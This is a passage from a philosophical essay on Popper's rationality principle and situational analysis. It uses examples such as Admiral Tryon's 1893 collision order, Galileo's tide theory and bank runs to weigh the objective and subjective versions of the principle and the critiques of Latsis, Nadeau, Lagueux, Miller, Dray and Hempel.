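Popper's colleague John Watkins discussed a suitable case in *Imperfect Rationality* (1970). On 22 June 1893, Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon was leading the British Mediterranean fleet in two columns off the coast of what is now Lebanon. The columns were six cables apart (a cable is about 200 yards). Tryon ordered them to reverse course by turning inwards, towards each other. Each ship normally needed a circle about four cables across, so each column would move four cables towards the other. That left a distance of

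6 − (2 × 4) = −2 cables,

which means that their paths would cross. HMS *Camperdown*, at the head of the other column, rammed Tryon's flagship, HMS *Victoria*. More than 350 men died, including Tryon.

One common explanation is that Tryon confused the radius of the turning circle with its diameter. He would then have expected the columns to finish

6 − (2 × 2) = 2 cables

apart, which was a normal distance. Suppose for now that this is what happened.

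The investigator can derive Tryon's order from the situation as he saw it, with turning circles half their true size, but not from the situation as it actually was. An admiral who knew the true size and wanted to finish two cables apart would have started ten cables apart. The true size of the circles explains why the ships collided, but not why Tryon told them to turn.

The third description includes what Tryon could have known. His staff commander had told him that the ships needed at least eight cables, and Tryon had agreed before he ordered six. The investigator would again derive a different order from the one he gave. But she learns that Tryon could have avoided his mistake, unlike an admiral whose manual gave the wrong figure.

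The third description also helps explain why the other column obeyed. Its commander, Rear-Admiral Albert Markham, saw the danger and hesitated. He told the court martial he then concluded that Tryon must be planning to lead his own column round the outside. Markham assumed that Tryon saw what any competent admiral should see, and looked for a plan that made the order sensible.

In *Popperian Situational Analysis*, Gorton recommends that a full model include both the actual situation and the agent's view of it, because the difference between them often explains the action. Tryon's case supports this advice, since a historian needs Tryon's view of the situation to explain his order and the actual distances to explain the collision.

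### How Popper's wording changed

The *objective version* of the rationality principle applies it to the situation as it actually is, and the *subjective version* applies it to the situation as the agent sees it. According to Palacio-Vera and Ayala, Latsis was the first to separate the two, in 1983. He associated the objective version with the economist Vilfredo Pareto and the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and the subjective one with Popper. The philosopher Robert Nadeau, who thought the objective version false and the subjective one irrefutable, later observed that Popper switches from one to the other within a single paper without saying so.

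In the first half of *The Rationality Principle*, Popper rejects as false the principle that agents always act appropriately to the situation "in which they find themselves". His counterexample is a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space. He adds that people differ greatly in how well they understand a situation, so some will act appropriately and others will not. Under this version of the principle, a misunderstanding is an exception. By the last page, Popper takes the principle to mean only that our actions are adequate to our problem situations "as we see them", so most misunderstandings are no longer exceptions.

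The change begins with a remark by Winston Churchill, who wrote in *The World Crisis* that wars are only lost, never won. If wars are competitions in incompetence, a model of war seems to need a principle of inadequate action. Popper answered that Churchill's incompetent leaders fail to see the situation as it is, but act adequately for the situation as they see it. To understand them, a historian needs a wider view than theirs to see how their limited experience or inflated aims led them to act as they did.

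Popper thought that Churchill used this method to analyse the failures of Generals Claude Auchinleck and Neil Ritchie in North Africa. In late May 1942, for example, Ritchie believed that Rommel's tanks were trapped against the British minefields and running out of supplies. He took several days to prepare a counter-attack, which would have been sensible if Rommel had been trapped. Meanwhile, Rommel's troops opened a supply route through the mines.

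Popper then extended the argument to madmen. Suppose a man stops drinking tap water because he is convinced his neighbours are poisoning it. His aim is to stay alive, and his information is the false theory about his neighbours. Given both, buying bottled water is adequate. Popper suggested that an investigator might even explain how such a man came to his theory. Some experience shattered his earlier, sane view of the world, and he replaced it with the most rational view he could find. He then had to protect the new view from all criticism, because the first piece of contrary evidence would destroy it and leave him with no view to act on.

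Popper's last example is Sigmund Freud's account of neurosis, in which a child adopts a neurosis because it is the best available way out of a situation the child can neither understand nor cope with. Popper compares the child to a man who jumps back from a car and collides with a cyclist. In the moment the man had to choose, jumping back looked like the lesser evil. Popper therefore considers it superficial to regard Freud as the discoverer of human irrationality, as many people do.

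Freud's theory is a surprising example for Popper to choose, given his complaints about psychoanalysis. How a patient saw their situation as a child is about as hard to check as anything an investigator could put into a model. The theory may have the form of a situational explanation and still be a poor explanation.

Palacio-Vera and Ayala report Koertge's observation that Popper at first applied the principle only to sane people, whose actions he called "rational" or "appropriate". Once he included madmen, he tended to call actions "adequate" or "in accordance with the situation". Koertge's explanation was that Popper had come to think of the situation as the agent's theory of it, and an action based on a mad theory may be adequate to that theory without being rational in any ordinary sense. In her own account, neither the agent's beliefs nor the agent's way of deciding has to be reasonable,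 so long as the agent assesses the problem systematically.

### Galileo's problem and Collingwood's re-enactment

Popper denied that a historian has to get inside the agent's head to include the agent's view in an explanation. In "On the Theory of the Objective Mind", an essay in his book *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he argued that historical understanding mainly aims at the hypothetical reconstruction of a problem situation. His main example was Galileo's theory of the tides.

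Galileo explained the tides without the moon by combining the earth's daily rotation with its motion around the sun. The two motions add up on the side facing away from the sun and oppose each other on the side facing it. Every place on earth therefore speeds up and slows down once a day, and Galileo thought this made the sea slosh about like water in a barge that changes speed.

Galileo's theory suggests one high tide a day, but most coasts have two, which come about fifty minutes later each day, in step with the moon. He knew about the second tide and attributed it to the length and depth of the sea basins. A historian can see from his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) what the problem was, why his solution was attractive and where it failed, without knowing what it felt like to be Galileo.

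The theory behind this appears in Popper's lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968), which distinguishes three "worlds". The first contains physical objects, the second mental states, and the third the products of thinking, such as problems, theories and arguments. Popper compares these products to a wasps' nest, which a biologist can study after the wasps have left. He claims that people learn more about how scientists think by studying their theories than about the theories by studying the scientists.

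One of Popper's examples concerns the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who invented a type of infinite sequence called a choice sequence. Brouwer's student Arend Heyting remarked that Brouwer might not have invented it if the mathematical tool of recursive functions had already existed. Heyting was describing the state of mathematics at the time and the gap that Brouwer filled, which Popper calls the situational logic of the invention. But Popper admits that recursive functions could have influenced Brouwer only if Brouwer had known about them.

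The word "objective" has caused confusion because it has two meanings here. The objective version of the situation is the situation as it really is, while an objective method is one that does not depend on anybody's state of mind. The economist D. Wade Hands, whom Palacio-Vera and Ayala cite, was puzzled that Popper adopted the subjective version while calling situational analysis a purely objective method. Galileo's theory of the tides is false, so it belongs to the situation as he saw it, but it is also a set of statements in a book, which a historian can examine as objectively as a true theory. Popper could therefore accept the subjective version without asking historians to reconstruct anyone's feelings.

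R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943), a British philosopher and expert on Roman Britain, seems to demand more. In *The Idea of History* (1946) he argued that historians understand past actions by re-enacting the thoughts behind them. In his example, a historian reading a Roman emperor's edict must do more than understand the words. She must picture the situation the emperor was trying to deal with, as he saw it, weigh the alternatives, and so go through the process that led him to his decision.

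Popper agreed with nearly all of this, but he thought re-enactment was only a useful check on the analysis of the situation. A historian may be unable to repeat the reasoning of someone far more gifted or extremely cruel, but can still analyse the problem that person faced. She may also include things the agent could not have thought. To see why Galileo's theory of the tides failed, she needs to know that the moon affects them, which Galileo denied.

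Popper's contrast partly depends on an unflattering view of Collingwood. As *Collingwood, Scientism and Historicism* explains, Collingwood's historian studies human beings only insofar as their actions express thoughts, and explains those actions by showing that they were reasonable. Collingwood was not recommending sympathy with the emperor's moods. *Does Popper Explain Historical Explanation?* (1995) also finds it odd that Popper chose to distinguish himself from Collingwood on this point. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper had written that even physicists may use a kind of sympathetic imagination and feel acquainted with the "whims and prejudices" of atoms. He considered this the physicist's private affair, and he could have said the same about the historian.

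Collingwood and Popper disagree about what the historian shares with the agent. Collingwood held that the same act of thought can lapse and then revive in another mind centuries later. Robson (2024), in *Acts of Thought and Re-Enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History*, reports that almost all scholars who have addressed this claim have rejected it. If Carol thinks something on Wednesday and Harold thinks it on Thursday, it is hard to see how the two could be the same act. Popper does not need the claim, because Carol and Harold can work on the same problem, and one can correct the other's account of it, without sharing an act of thought.

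### The case for the agent's view

Hayek gave a more general reason for starting from the agent's view. In *The Facts of the Social Sciences* (1943), he argued that social scientists cannot define most of the things they study by their physical properties. A coin, a banknote and an entry in a bank's computer have little in common physically, but all three are money because people treat them as money. Hayek thought the definition of such a thing has to mention a purpose, a person who has it, and an object that this person considers suitable for it. He concluded that anything an observer knows about the object but the agent does not cannot help to explain the agent's action.

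Palacio-Vera and Ayala apply this to bank runs. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 million euros, keeps 20 million in cash and has lent the rest to reliable borrowers who will repay it over ten years. An accountant would call the bank sound. But if depositors expect withdrawals of more than 20 million euros this week, each has good reason to withdraw first, and together they can close the bank. Palacio-Vera and Ayala conclude that an investigator does better to describe the bank as the depositors see it than as an independent analyst would.

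This is good advice about the accountant, but it does not establish the subjective version. Each depositor has to consider what the others believe, and she can be wrong about it. If she stays at home because she thinks everyone is calm, while a queue is forming outside the bank, she has misjudged her situation. The queue and the fears of the people in it are part of her situation whether she knows about them or not. Hayek shows that an investigator cannot describe a social situation without mentioning beliefs, but these need not be the beliefs of the person whose action the investigator is explaining.

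His claim about superior knowledge is also too strong. Tryon did not reason from the true size of the turning circles, so it cannot be one of his reasons for ordering six cables. But a historian who did not know it would not know that the order needed a special explanation, and would not look for the error behind it.

Palacio-Vera and Ayala also object to the phrase "as it actually is". Popper taught that all knowledge is conjecture, so an investigator never has the actual situation to work from. In their reformulation, an investigator using the objective version describes the situation as *she* believes it is, while one using the subjective version describes it as she believes the *agents* believe it is. Both descriptions are conjectures that others can criticise. Palacio-Vera and Ayala compare the subjective version to a newspaper beauty contest that John Maynard Keynes used to explain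 the stock market, in which readers win by choosing the faces they expect other readers to choose.

The reminder is useful, but the reformulation blurs the distinction between whose belief a statement expresses and what the statement is about. A doctor who says that a patient has measles is reporting her own belief, which may be wrong, but her statement is about the patient. Likewise, "the columns were too close" is a fallible statement about the ships, not about the historian. Investigators can keep Popper's original wording, which describes what each version is about, and still admit that they may be mistaken.

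Palacio-Vera and Ayala's strongest argument concerns mistakes that people repeat. An investigator who derives behaviour from her own view of the situation is assuming that the agents, on average, share that view. She can allow for random slips but not for errors that most of them make in the same direction. Suppose that potatoes sell for 100 − q euros a tonne when farmers bring q thousand tonnes to market, and that farmers plant one thousand tonnes for every euro of the price they expect. If they see the situation correctly, the price they expect is the price they get:

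e = 100 − e, so e = 50.

The price stays at 50 euros. Suppose instead that the farmers expect last year's price, which was 60. They plant 60 thousand tonnes, and the price drops to 40. The next year they plant 40 thousand tonnes, and the price rises to 60 again. An investigator who knows how the farmers form their expectations can explain these swings, which nobody intended. If she assumes that they see the market as she does, she will predict a steady price.

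Palacio-Vera and Ayala think economists often use the objective version because it produces clearer predictions. If an investigator using it predicts that the price will stay at 50 euros and it doesn't, she has misdescribed the situation. If she uses the subjective version to predict swings and the price settles down in the third year, she can reply that the farmers must have learned from experience. They may have, but she can give that reply whatever the price does.

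Palacio-Vera and Ayala therefore base the choice on how independent the situation is of people's beliefs about it, and ask anyone who uses the objective version to show that it is independent enough. That is sensible as long as anyone who uses the subjective version must also show that the agents held the beliefs attributed to them. Ayala and Palacio-Vera (2015), in *Some Reflections on Popper's Approach to Rationality and Its Implications*, had already called the objective version a limiting case.

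### Ascribing whatever belief fits

Latsis saw that the subjective version covers more actions than the objective one but explains each of them less well. An investigator can always claim afterwards that an action was adequate to the situation as the agent saw it. Tryon ordered six cables, so he must have thought the turning circles were two cables across. If he had ordered four, the investigator could say he must have thought they were one cable across. For any order, some belief would have made it sensible, and the investigator can find that belief by working backwards from the order.

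Popper considered a version of this objection in *The Rationality Principle*, where he asked whether explaining even madness in this way makes the principle a tautology. He replied that it cannot be a tautology because it is false, though approximately right. This does not answer Latsis, because even if people sometimes act inadequately given how they see their situation, an investigator who is free to choose which beliefs to attribute to them never has to admit that a particular person did so. The investigator can suppose, for example, that the flustered driver thought he had seen a gap.

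A dispute about Roman law illustrates the problem. Metzger (2004), in *Quare?*, discusses a passage on sales in the *Digest*, the collection of older legal writings that the emperor Justinian's compilers edited in the sixth century. An heir sells land for whatever price the previous owner paid, but the previous owner turns out to have received it as a gift. The passage treats this as a sale whose condition has failed, which is an odd analogy, and scholars suspect that the compilers added it. The legal historian David Daube suggested that Justinian was proud of his ruling that a sale at a price to be fixed by a third person is conditional, and that the compilers were so taken with the ruling that they applied it here too.

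The text would look just as it does if the compilers had this enthusiasm. But Metzger asks whether there is any reason to accept the motive apart from this fit, and imagines a critic complaining that the explanation "is true if it's true". He still admires Daube's way of working and defends bold guesses of this kind.

Justinian's ruling of 530 survives, and its wording about a sale without a price resembles that of this passage. Metzger also refers to another passage, on hire, that the compilers appear to have altered in line with the ruling. This evidence makes it more likely that they had the ruling in mind as they worked, but it does not show that they had it in mind here, where no third person fixes anything.

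The same kind of evidence can help explain Tryon's order, because confusing the radius with the diameter is only one possible explanation for it. Some naval writers have argued that he made no arithmetical mistake and intended one column to pass round the outside of the other. The two columns could then have turned safely from six cables apart. Both explanations fit the order, so we need other evidence to choose between them.

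Tryon's instructions support the second explanation, that he planned to send one column round the other. He signalled each column to turn "preserving the order of the fleet". For the column on the right to be on the right again after both had reversed course, their paths had to cross, so one had to go round the other. His conversation with the staff commander supports the first explanation, that he miscalculated. He agreed that the manoeuvre needed eight cables, which he had no obvious reason to do if he planned to send one column round the other. Survivors also reported that he said, as the ship was sinking, that it was all his fault. This fits a miscalculation somewhat better than a plan that Markham had misunderstood, although a commander might also blame himself for an unclear signal.

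The evidence does not settle the question, but it does show that the objection fails when the ascribed belief can be tested independently. An investigator who ascribes a belief to explain one action has to accept what it implies for the agent's other actions, and for anything the agent wrote or said. A letter can refute the ascription, as the letter to Charlemagne would. Later behaviour can too, even the madman's. If he buys bottled water because of his neighbours but also accepts tea from them, or drinks from the tap at night, he probably does not hold the theory that the investigator ascribed to him. Where no such evidence exists, as with the thoughts of a small child whom an analyst meets only thirty years later, the subjective version can make an action intelligible without giving a reason to believe the explanation.

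### Whether psychology returns

Ascribing beliefs does not by itself require a psychological theory. The evidence about Tryon consists of signals, testimony and arithmetic, and a naval historian can weigh it without knowing any laws of thought. She ascribes to him the content of a mistake, which is enough to derive his order. Another officer could have made the same mistake for quite different reasons.

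The situation as Tryon saw it explains his action, but not why he made the mistake when the correct figure was available. In Popper's terms, the historian also wants to know why Tryon did not see the situation as he could and should have. Sometimes she can answer such a question by describing an earlier situation. Galileo could have taken the moon's influence seriously, since Kepler had proposed it, and he explained in his writings why he refused. But Tryon had just heard the right figure from his own officer, so a lack of information can't explain why he ignored it. The historian is likely to turn to overconfidence or a lapse of attention instead.

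Popper himself used psychology to explain some mistaken views. In *The Rationality Principle* he attributes the errors of war leaders partly to their "limited or overexcited imagination", and says that people may cling to a fixed belief because they fear having to give up the basis of their whole lives. Neither an overexcited imagination nor fear is an aim or a piece of information. His method can explain what people do because of a mistaken view, and often how they reached it. But when they had every opportunity to see better, his own examples rely on the psychology he wanted to leave out.

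## Whether the rationality principle is a law, a falsehood or a rule of method

However an investigator describes the situation, she needs the rationality principle to derive an action from it. Popper's remarks about the principle are hard to combine. In *The Rationality Principle* he makes six claims about it:

- It is almost empty.
- It is not valid a priori, which would mean that we could know it to be true without observing how people behave.
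- It is false.
- It is nevertheless a good approximation to the truth.
- It is part of every, or nearly every, testable social theory.
- Investigators should not blame it when such a theory fails a test.

Palacio-Vera and Ayala report that Latsis found this account "obscure and unsatisfactory". Popper, famous for asking scientists to give up refuted theories, asked social scientists to keep a principle that he thought everyday experience had refuted. Some critics told him to decide whether the principle was a rule of method or an empirical conjecture. He said it was an empirical conjecture and added a rule of method about how to treat it.

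### The flustered driver

One exception makes a universal statement false. Popper's exception is the flustered driver who cannot find a parking space. Suppose he is late for a job interview. His car is 4.5 metres long, and the only gap in the street is 4.2 metres. He has seen that the gap is too short, and a minute ago he passed a sign for a car park with free spaces. He reverses into the gap anyway, hits the car behind, pulls out and tries again. Given his aim and his information, the appropriate action is to drive to the car park.

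Popper gives none of these details, but the example needs something like them. A driver who keeps circling the block may be acting appropriately, because a space may open up, and one who misjudges the gap acts appropriately to the situation as he sees it. The driver is a clear exception only if he knows that he cannot succeed.

A false statement cannot be valid a priori, so the example separates Popper from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who held that we know without any observation that people act purposefully. Lagueux (1993), in *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, reports that Latsis kept associating Popper with Mises and that Popper rejected the association at every opportunity.

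The example also has an awkward consequence, which Popper accepted. If the principle is false, every explanation that uses it has a false premise, even when the description of the situation is true. False premises can still imply a true conclusion. "All birds can fly" is false because of penguins, but together with "a robin is a bird" it implies that robins can fly. It is less obvious that a false premise can explain anything.

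### Popper's reasons for protecting it

Suppose a man inherits 10,000 euros. He owes that much on a loan at 2 per cent interest, and he could put the money into a savings account at 4 per cent. Before tax, the savings would earn him 400 euros in the first year and the loan would cost him 200, so saving would leave him 200 euros better off than repaying the loan. An economist who assumes that he wants as much money as possible concludes that he will save the inheritance, but he repays the loan.

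She could blame the rationality principle and conclude that he acted inappropriately, but she would learn very little, since she already knew that people sometimes do. If she keeps the principle, she has to look for something missing from her model. Perhaps he is about to apply for a mortgage, and the bank will lend him less while he has another loan to repay. Or perhaps the loan is secured on his van, and he cannot sell the van until he has paid it off.

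Repaying the loan is appropriate in both models, but they differ in what else he should do. If he wants a mortgage, he should apply for one soon and also pay off the sofa he is buying in instalments. If he wants to sell the van, he should advertise it, and he has no reason to hurry with the sofa. By checking which he does, the economist can learn how banks treat existing debts or what happens to goods that secure a loan, and either fact may help her explain what other borrowers do.

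Popper's main argument for the policy is that the model is more informative than the principle and easier to test, so investigators learn more by revising the model. He gives three more arguments. The principle is close enough to the truth that a drastic failure will usually be due to the model. Replacing the principle would make model-building arbitrary. Finally, a test compares rival theories as wholes, and most rivals share the principle, so the result seldom counts against it. For example, the mortgage and van models both assume that the man acted appropriately.

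Some arithmetic shows how far the argument from nearness to the truth goes. Suppose that 40 per cent of first models are wrong, that people act inappropriately in 5 per cent of cases, that the two are independent, and that either leads to a failed prediction. Predictions then fail in

1 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.43,

or 43 per cent of cases. The model is wrong in 0.40 / 0.43, or 93 per cent, of these failures, so it makes sense to check the model first. But suppose investigators have checked their models so thoroughly that only 1 per cent are wrong. Predictions now fail in

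1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595,

or about 6 per cent of cases. The model is wrong in only 17 per cent of these failures, and the person acted inappropriately in 84 per cent. (In a few cases, both happen.) Popper's policy is therefore a good way to begin an investigation but a poor way to end one. Lagueux makes a similar point about the driver. Everything in the model of his situation may be true, and it makes no sense to blame a true model on the grounds that the principle holds for most other people.

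The argument about arbitrariness works against an explanation such as "he repaid the loan on a whim", which would fit anything he did, but it works less well against a specific alternative. Suppose the economist proposes that some people find debt so unpleasant that they will pay to get rid of it. If the man is one of them, he should settle bills on the day they arrive and refuse to buy by instalments even when there is no interest. This hypothesis is as easy to test as the one about the mortgage.

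The argument from shared assumptions fails when one of the rival theories does not use the rationality principle, as is the case with some psychological theories. Miller concludes that none of the four arguments shows that every social theory must include the principle. Boudewijn de Bruin, in *Popper's Conception of the Rationality Principle in the Social Sciences* (2006), likewise considers Popper's arguments for its status "quite weak". The arguments do still give investigators a good reason to suspect the model before the principle.

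### Popper's own rule and Lakatos's hard core

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper allowed scientists to rescue a theory with a new hypothesis only if the hypothesis made the whole theory easier to refute. The mortgage hypothesis meets this condition because it implies that the man will apply to a bank, whereas "He must have had some good reason" implies nothing further. An investigator can keep the rationality principle and revise the model without breaking Popper's rule, as long as each new model leads to new tests. But if she would keep the principle whatever the tests showed, she breaks the rule, or at least its spirit.

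Lagueux thinks that Popper demands refutable theories and protects the rationality principle for the same purpose, which is to increase understanding and keep out ad hoc explanations. He adds that requiring empirical proof for a decision about method would be absurd. But investigators can still judge such a decision by its results, as Lakatos proposed.

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Lakatos argued that scientists normally protect the "hard core" of assumptions in a research programme. When a prediction fails, they change the less central assumptions around it. For example, when astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws implied, they kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it should be. Later they also tried to explain a discrepancy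 in Mercury's orbit by assuming an unknown planet, this time closer to the sun than Mercury. Nobody found that planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

Popper's policy resembles the protection of Newton's laws, but Lakatos thought it reasonable to keep a hard core only while the programme kept successfully predicting new facts. Popper gives no condition for abandoning the rationality principle. A case like Mercury's would also be hard to find in the social sciences. Astronomers could recognise a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of only about a hundredth of a degree per century because Newton's laws gave exact results. The rationality principle contains no numbers, so a social scientist can nearly always suppose that she has left something out of her model. By Lakatos's standard, she should go on protecting the principle if such revisions in her field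 keep leading to discoveries, as with Neptune, but try something else if they only restate what people did, as when economists add a sense of duty solely to account for voting.

### Nadeau's dilemma

Nadeau argued in 1993 that neither version of the principle can do what Popper wanted, because the objective version is false and the subjective one is irrefutable, and an irrefutable statement cannot be an empirical law. Nadeau thought Popper finally chose the subjective version, which left him, against his will, with a principle that is valid a priori. The philosopher Merrilee Salmon, whom Miller cites, likewise concluded that such a principle either has no empirical content or is false.

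Lagueux replies that the driver is an exception even to the subjective version, because he sees that his car will not fit. Lagueux contrasts the driver with Popper's pedestrian, who had not seen the cyclist when he jumped back from a car.

Whether the driver is an exception to the rationality principle depends on what belongs to the situation as he sees it. If this includes how he regards his own behaviour, he may be letting off steam or protesting against a city that provides too few parking spaces, and then he is no longer an exception. Lagueux admits that the driver is harder to distinguish from the pedestrian than Popper supposed, and finds Popper's psychology naive.

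Winch illustrated the same difficulty with chess, in an objection that Miller discusses. A chess player normally aims to checkmate his opponent, but one playing against his boss may also want to please him. If he loses his queen to a simple trap, his move was inappropriate for winning but may have been appropriate for pleasing his boss. Miller concludes that to avoid inventing convenient aims, an investigator has to look for evidence of the player's motives, for instance by asking him.

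Such evidence also answers Nadeau. Suppose the player looked dismayed when he lost the queen, spent the evening replaying the game to find his mistake, and has never flattered his boss. He was almost certainly trying to win. If he also knew the trap well and had plenty of time, his move is an exception to the subjective version. That version is irrefutable only if investigators may attribute aims and beliefs without evidence.

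### True in most cases

Lagueux takes Popper to mean that the principle is false only because people's actions occasionally contradict it, so it can still be a good approximation. A difficulty for this reading is Popper's remark that the principle has "little or nothing to do" with the claim that people act rationally always, mainly or in most cases. According to Lagueux, Popper was thinking here of rationality as a personal attitude, the readiness to correct one's beliefs. Someone committed to fixed views lacks this attitude even if the views happen to be right, and Popper compares such a person to a madman.

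Miller finds no textual evidence for this interpretation, and he seems to be right. Immediately after the remark, Popper contrasts the claim about how people act with his advice to put all theoretical effort into the model. He discusses the personal attitude only several pages later. But other passages support Lagueux. Palacio-Vera and Ayala mention one in *The Open Society*, where Popper refers to the general law that sane people as a rule act more or less rationally.

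Miller also asks why Popper defended a false statement if he meant only that people usually act appropriately, which is arguably true. One answer is that Popper needed a universal statement for his deductions. "Most people in Richard's position stop and look" makes it probable that Richard stopped, but does not imply it. Saying that people always act appropriately makes the deduction valid, but gives it a false premise.

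The rationality principle may be less empty than Popper thought, whether it holds always or usually. Koertge argued in 1979 that he had underestimated both its empirical content and how open it is to criticism. She pointed out that, under the principle, the content of theories causally affects what people physically do. One could test this at a railway station by telling half the passengers for Lyon that their train leaves from platform 4 and the other half that it leaves from platform 9. If they want to catch the train and have no other information, the two groups should walk to different platforms. Nobody needs to run this experiment, because everyone knows how it would turn out. But a claim can be obvious and still have empirical content, like the law of gravity's prediction that a dropped stone will fall.

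Popper's remark that we learn little from exceptions to the principle is also doubtful. We learn little from knowing only that exceptions exist, but it would be worth knowing whether late drivers ignore an available car park more often than drivers with time to spare, and whether a larger sign would help.

### A rule for investigators

Notturno regards the principle as a rule about what counts as a rational explanation, not a hypothesis about people. The rule requires investigators to assume that people acted adequately, at least to the situation as they saw it. He agrees that, as a hypothesis, the claim that everyone acts adequately is clearly false. He compares calling NATO's leaders mad with trying to explain Mercury's orbit by saying that planetary motion follows no general laws, which would be no use even if it were true.

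According to Palacio-Vera and Ayala, De Bruin proposes a "rule of rationality" that one should always try to explain human behaviour in terms of reasons. He models it on Popper's treatment of causality in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. No observation can refute the claim that every event has a causal explanation, because failing to find an explanation does not show that there is none. Popper therefore excluded the claim from science but kept a corresponding rule that scientists should never give up the search for causal explanations.

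Palacio-Vera writes in *The Rationality Principle: An Attempt at Synthesis* (2023) that most commentators now prefer to read the principle as a rule of method. He suggests instead that it is primarily the scientific version of a shortcut that ordinary people use, without noticing, to explain and predict what others do. This would explain why the speakers in Budapest used Popper's method without mentioning him, but it does not determine whether the principle is true.

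The main difficulty for Notturno and de Bruin is that Popper called the principle false, and a rule cannot be false. A rule also cannot serve as a premise. "Always look for reasons", together with a description of the street, does not imply that Richard stopped beside the van. To derive that conclusion, the investigator needs a statement about what people do, which is why Koertge's third step is "Agents always act appropriately to their situation".

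In a later work that Palacio-Vera and Ayala cite, Lagueux separates the principle, which is an empirical statement, from the decision to protect it, which rests on a rule of method. This removes most of the apparent contradictions in what Popper wrote. The principle is almost empty, false, near the truth and part of social theories, while the rule is not to blame it when a theory fails. Similarly, the statement "the defendant is innocent" may be false, but the rule that courts should presume innocence is neither true nor false. However, courts also have a standard of proof for when to give up the presumption, and Popper's policy has no equivalent.

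### Dray and Hempel on whether a factual premise is needed

The Canadian philosopher William Dray argued in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that historians can explain an action without any general statement about what people do. He took one of his examples from the historian G. M. Trevelyan. In 1688 Louis XIV of France withdrew his military pressure on the Dutch, which left William of Orange free to sail to England and soon to take the throne. Louis had calculated that a landing would start a long civil war in England, during which he could conquer Europe at leisure. Dray thought this calculation explains the withdrawal because it shows that withdrawing was the thing to do for someone who saw matters as Louis did.

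The historian relies on what Dray called a principle of action, which has the form "in a situation of this type, the thing to do is X". The principle is a judgment about what to do rather than a generalization about what people usually do, so someone who fails to do X does not refute it. It corresponds to the second of Koertge's steps, and Dray thought the explanation needs no third.

Carl Hempel, a philosopher who held that explanations require general laws, objected that the evaluation shows only what it would have been reasonable for Louis to do. It gives no grounds for expecting that he did it, since he might have seen the advantages of withdrawing his army and still kept it in place. In *Rational Action* (1962) and later work, Hempel therefore added the factual premises that Louis was a rational agent at the time and that any rational agent in such a situation will do X.

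Dray's supporters can answer that the historian already knows what Louis did and wants to know what he hoped to gain by it. But a person can have a good reason for an action and perform it for a different reason, as the American philosopher Donald Davidson stressed in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose Louis had made the calculation but had withdrawn because his war minister wanted the troops elsewhere. The calculation would still have made withdrawing sensible, but it would not explain why he withdrew. To explain the withdrawal by the calculation, the historian has to claim that Louis acted on it on this occasion. Hempel was therefore right that the explanation needs a factual premise, but this one is enough, and it is weaker than his.

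Like Dray, Popper thought that explaining an action mainly means showing that it was appropriate, and that this does not require laws about how particular kinds of people behave. Like Hempel, he thought that the explanation is a deduction and needs a factual premise to connect what was appropriate with what the agent did. But Hempel's first premise is about Louis alone and may be true, because Louis may have been thinking clearly that summer. To establish it, a historian would have to investigate his state of mind or how he usually made decisions. Popper avoided the need for this by using a premise about all agents, but that premise is false.

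### The principle as an idealisation

Miller tries to show how the rationality principle can help to explain an action even if it is false. He starts from Popper's comments on the astronomers' model of the solar system, which treats planets as points and leaves out meteorites, cosmic dust and the pressure of sunlight. The model is strictly false because it simplifies all the planets in the same way, not because it describes a few of them incorrectly. Miller argues that the rationality principle is false in this sense, so how close it is to the truth does not depend on how often people act appropriately.

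He distinguishes two kinds of simplification. An *idealisation* represents something as simpler than it is, as when a physicist assumes a surface without friction. An *abstraction* leaves something out without saying anything false about it, as when she does not mention the colour of a pendulum. On Miller's reading, the principle combines one idealisation with two abstractions:

1. Agents do what best serves their goals in the objective situation, as they would if nothing limited or distracted their thinking. This is the idealisation.
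2. The model leaves out the agents' general knowledge and beliefs, such as Richard's knowledge of Sanskrit, because they do not affect the action.
3. The model leaves out the agents' motives and states of mind. These do affect what people do, but the idealisation allows the investigator to ignore them.

Miller explains the second abstraction by comparing it with the physics of gases. The internal structure of molecules affects how strongly they attract one another, and therefore the pressure of a gas. But a physicist who assumes that molecules are perfectly elastic balls with no attraction between them need not describe what is inside them. Similarly, an investigator who assumes that people act with complete rationality need not describe what goes on in their heads.

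This makes sense of Popper's attitude to questionnaires. When researchers asked business people how they made decisions, many gave reasons other than maximising profit. Popper replied that such answers are not necessarily relevant to a theory about the logic of their situation. His reply is reasonable if the theory already predicts prices well. But if economists are still investigating whether firms come close to the ideal, they can't use the ideal as a reason to ignore evidence that firms fall short of it.

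A simplification can also be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Notturno gives the example of a map that places St Stephen's Cathedral on the outskirts of Vienna instead of in the centre. The map would mislead a tourist, but it is adequate for showing that the cathedral is in Vienna and not in Graz. Likewise, a model of fully rational firms may explain why builders lose their jobs in winter but not why one firm waited a month longer than the others.

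When an idealised model is not accurate enough, scientists can often correct it step by step. The time a simple pendulum takes to swing across and back is

T = 2π × √(L / g),

where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum one metre long, this gives about 2.01 seconds. The formula ignores the air and the weight of the cord, and it assumes a small swing. If the pendulum swings 30 degrees to each side, it takes about 1.7 per cent longer, and physicists can add this correction and others to the formula. Miller thinks that social scientists can correct the assumption of complete rationality in the same way. His main example is prospect theory, which he regards as a correction of expected utility theory. The principle would then keep its place as the starting point even where people regularly depart from it.

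Miller admits that this does not give the principle the status Popper claimed for it. An investigator may want to explain the correction itself, for instance why people dislike losses more than they enjoy gains. She cannot do this by assuming complete rationality, because the correction describes how people depart from it. Popper's use of Freud has the same limit, because a child's good reason for adopting a neurosis does not explain why the adult keeps it after the situation has changed. To explain that, one would have to add something like a law that childhood habits are hard to lose. Popper granted that explanations may include some psychology, such as the wish to avoid pain, but he considered it trivial, and a law about which habits last and why would not be.

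A difference between the two kinds of correction also weakens Miller's comparison. Physicists derive the extra 1.7 per cent from Newton's laws, which also gave them the simple formula, but psychologists had to discover people's dislike of losses by experiment because it can't be derived from the rationality principle. Similarly, an investigator can use the principle to work out that the flustered driver should have gone to the car park, but to explain why he kept reversing into the gap, she needs to know how being late affects people's attention.
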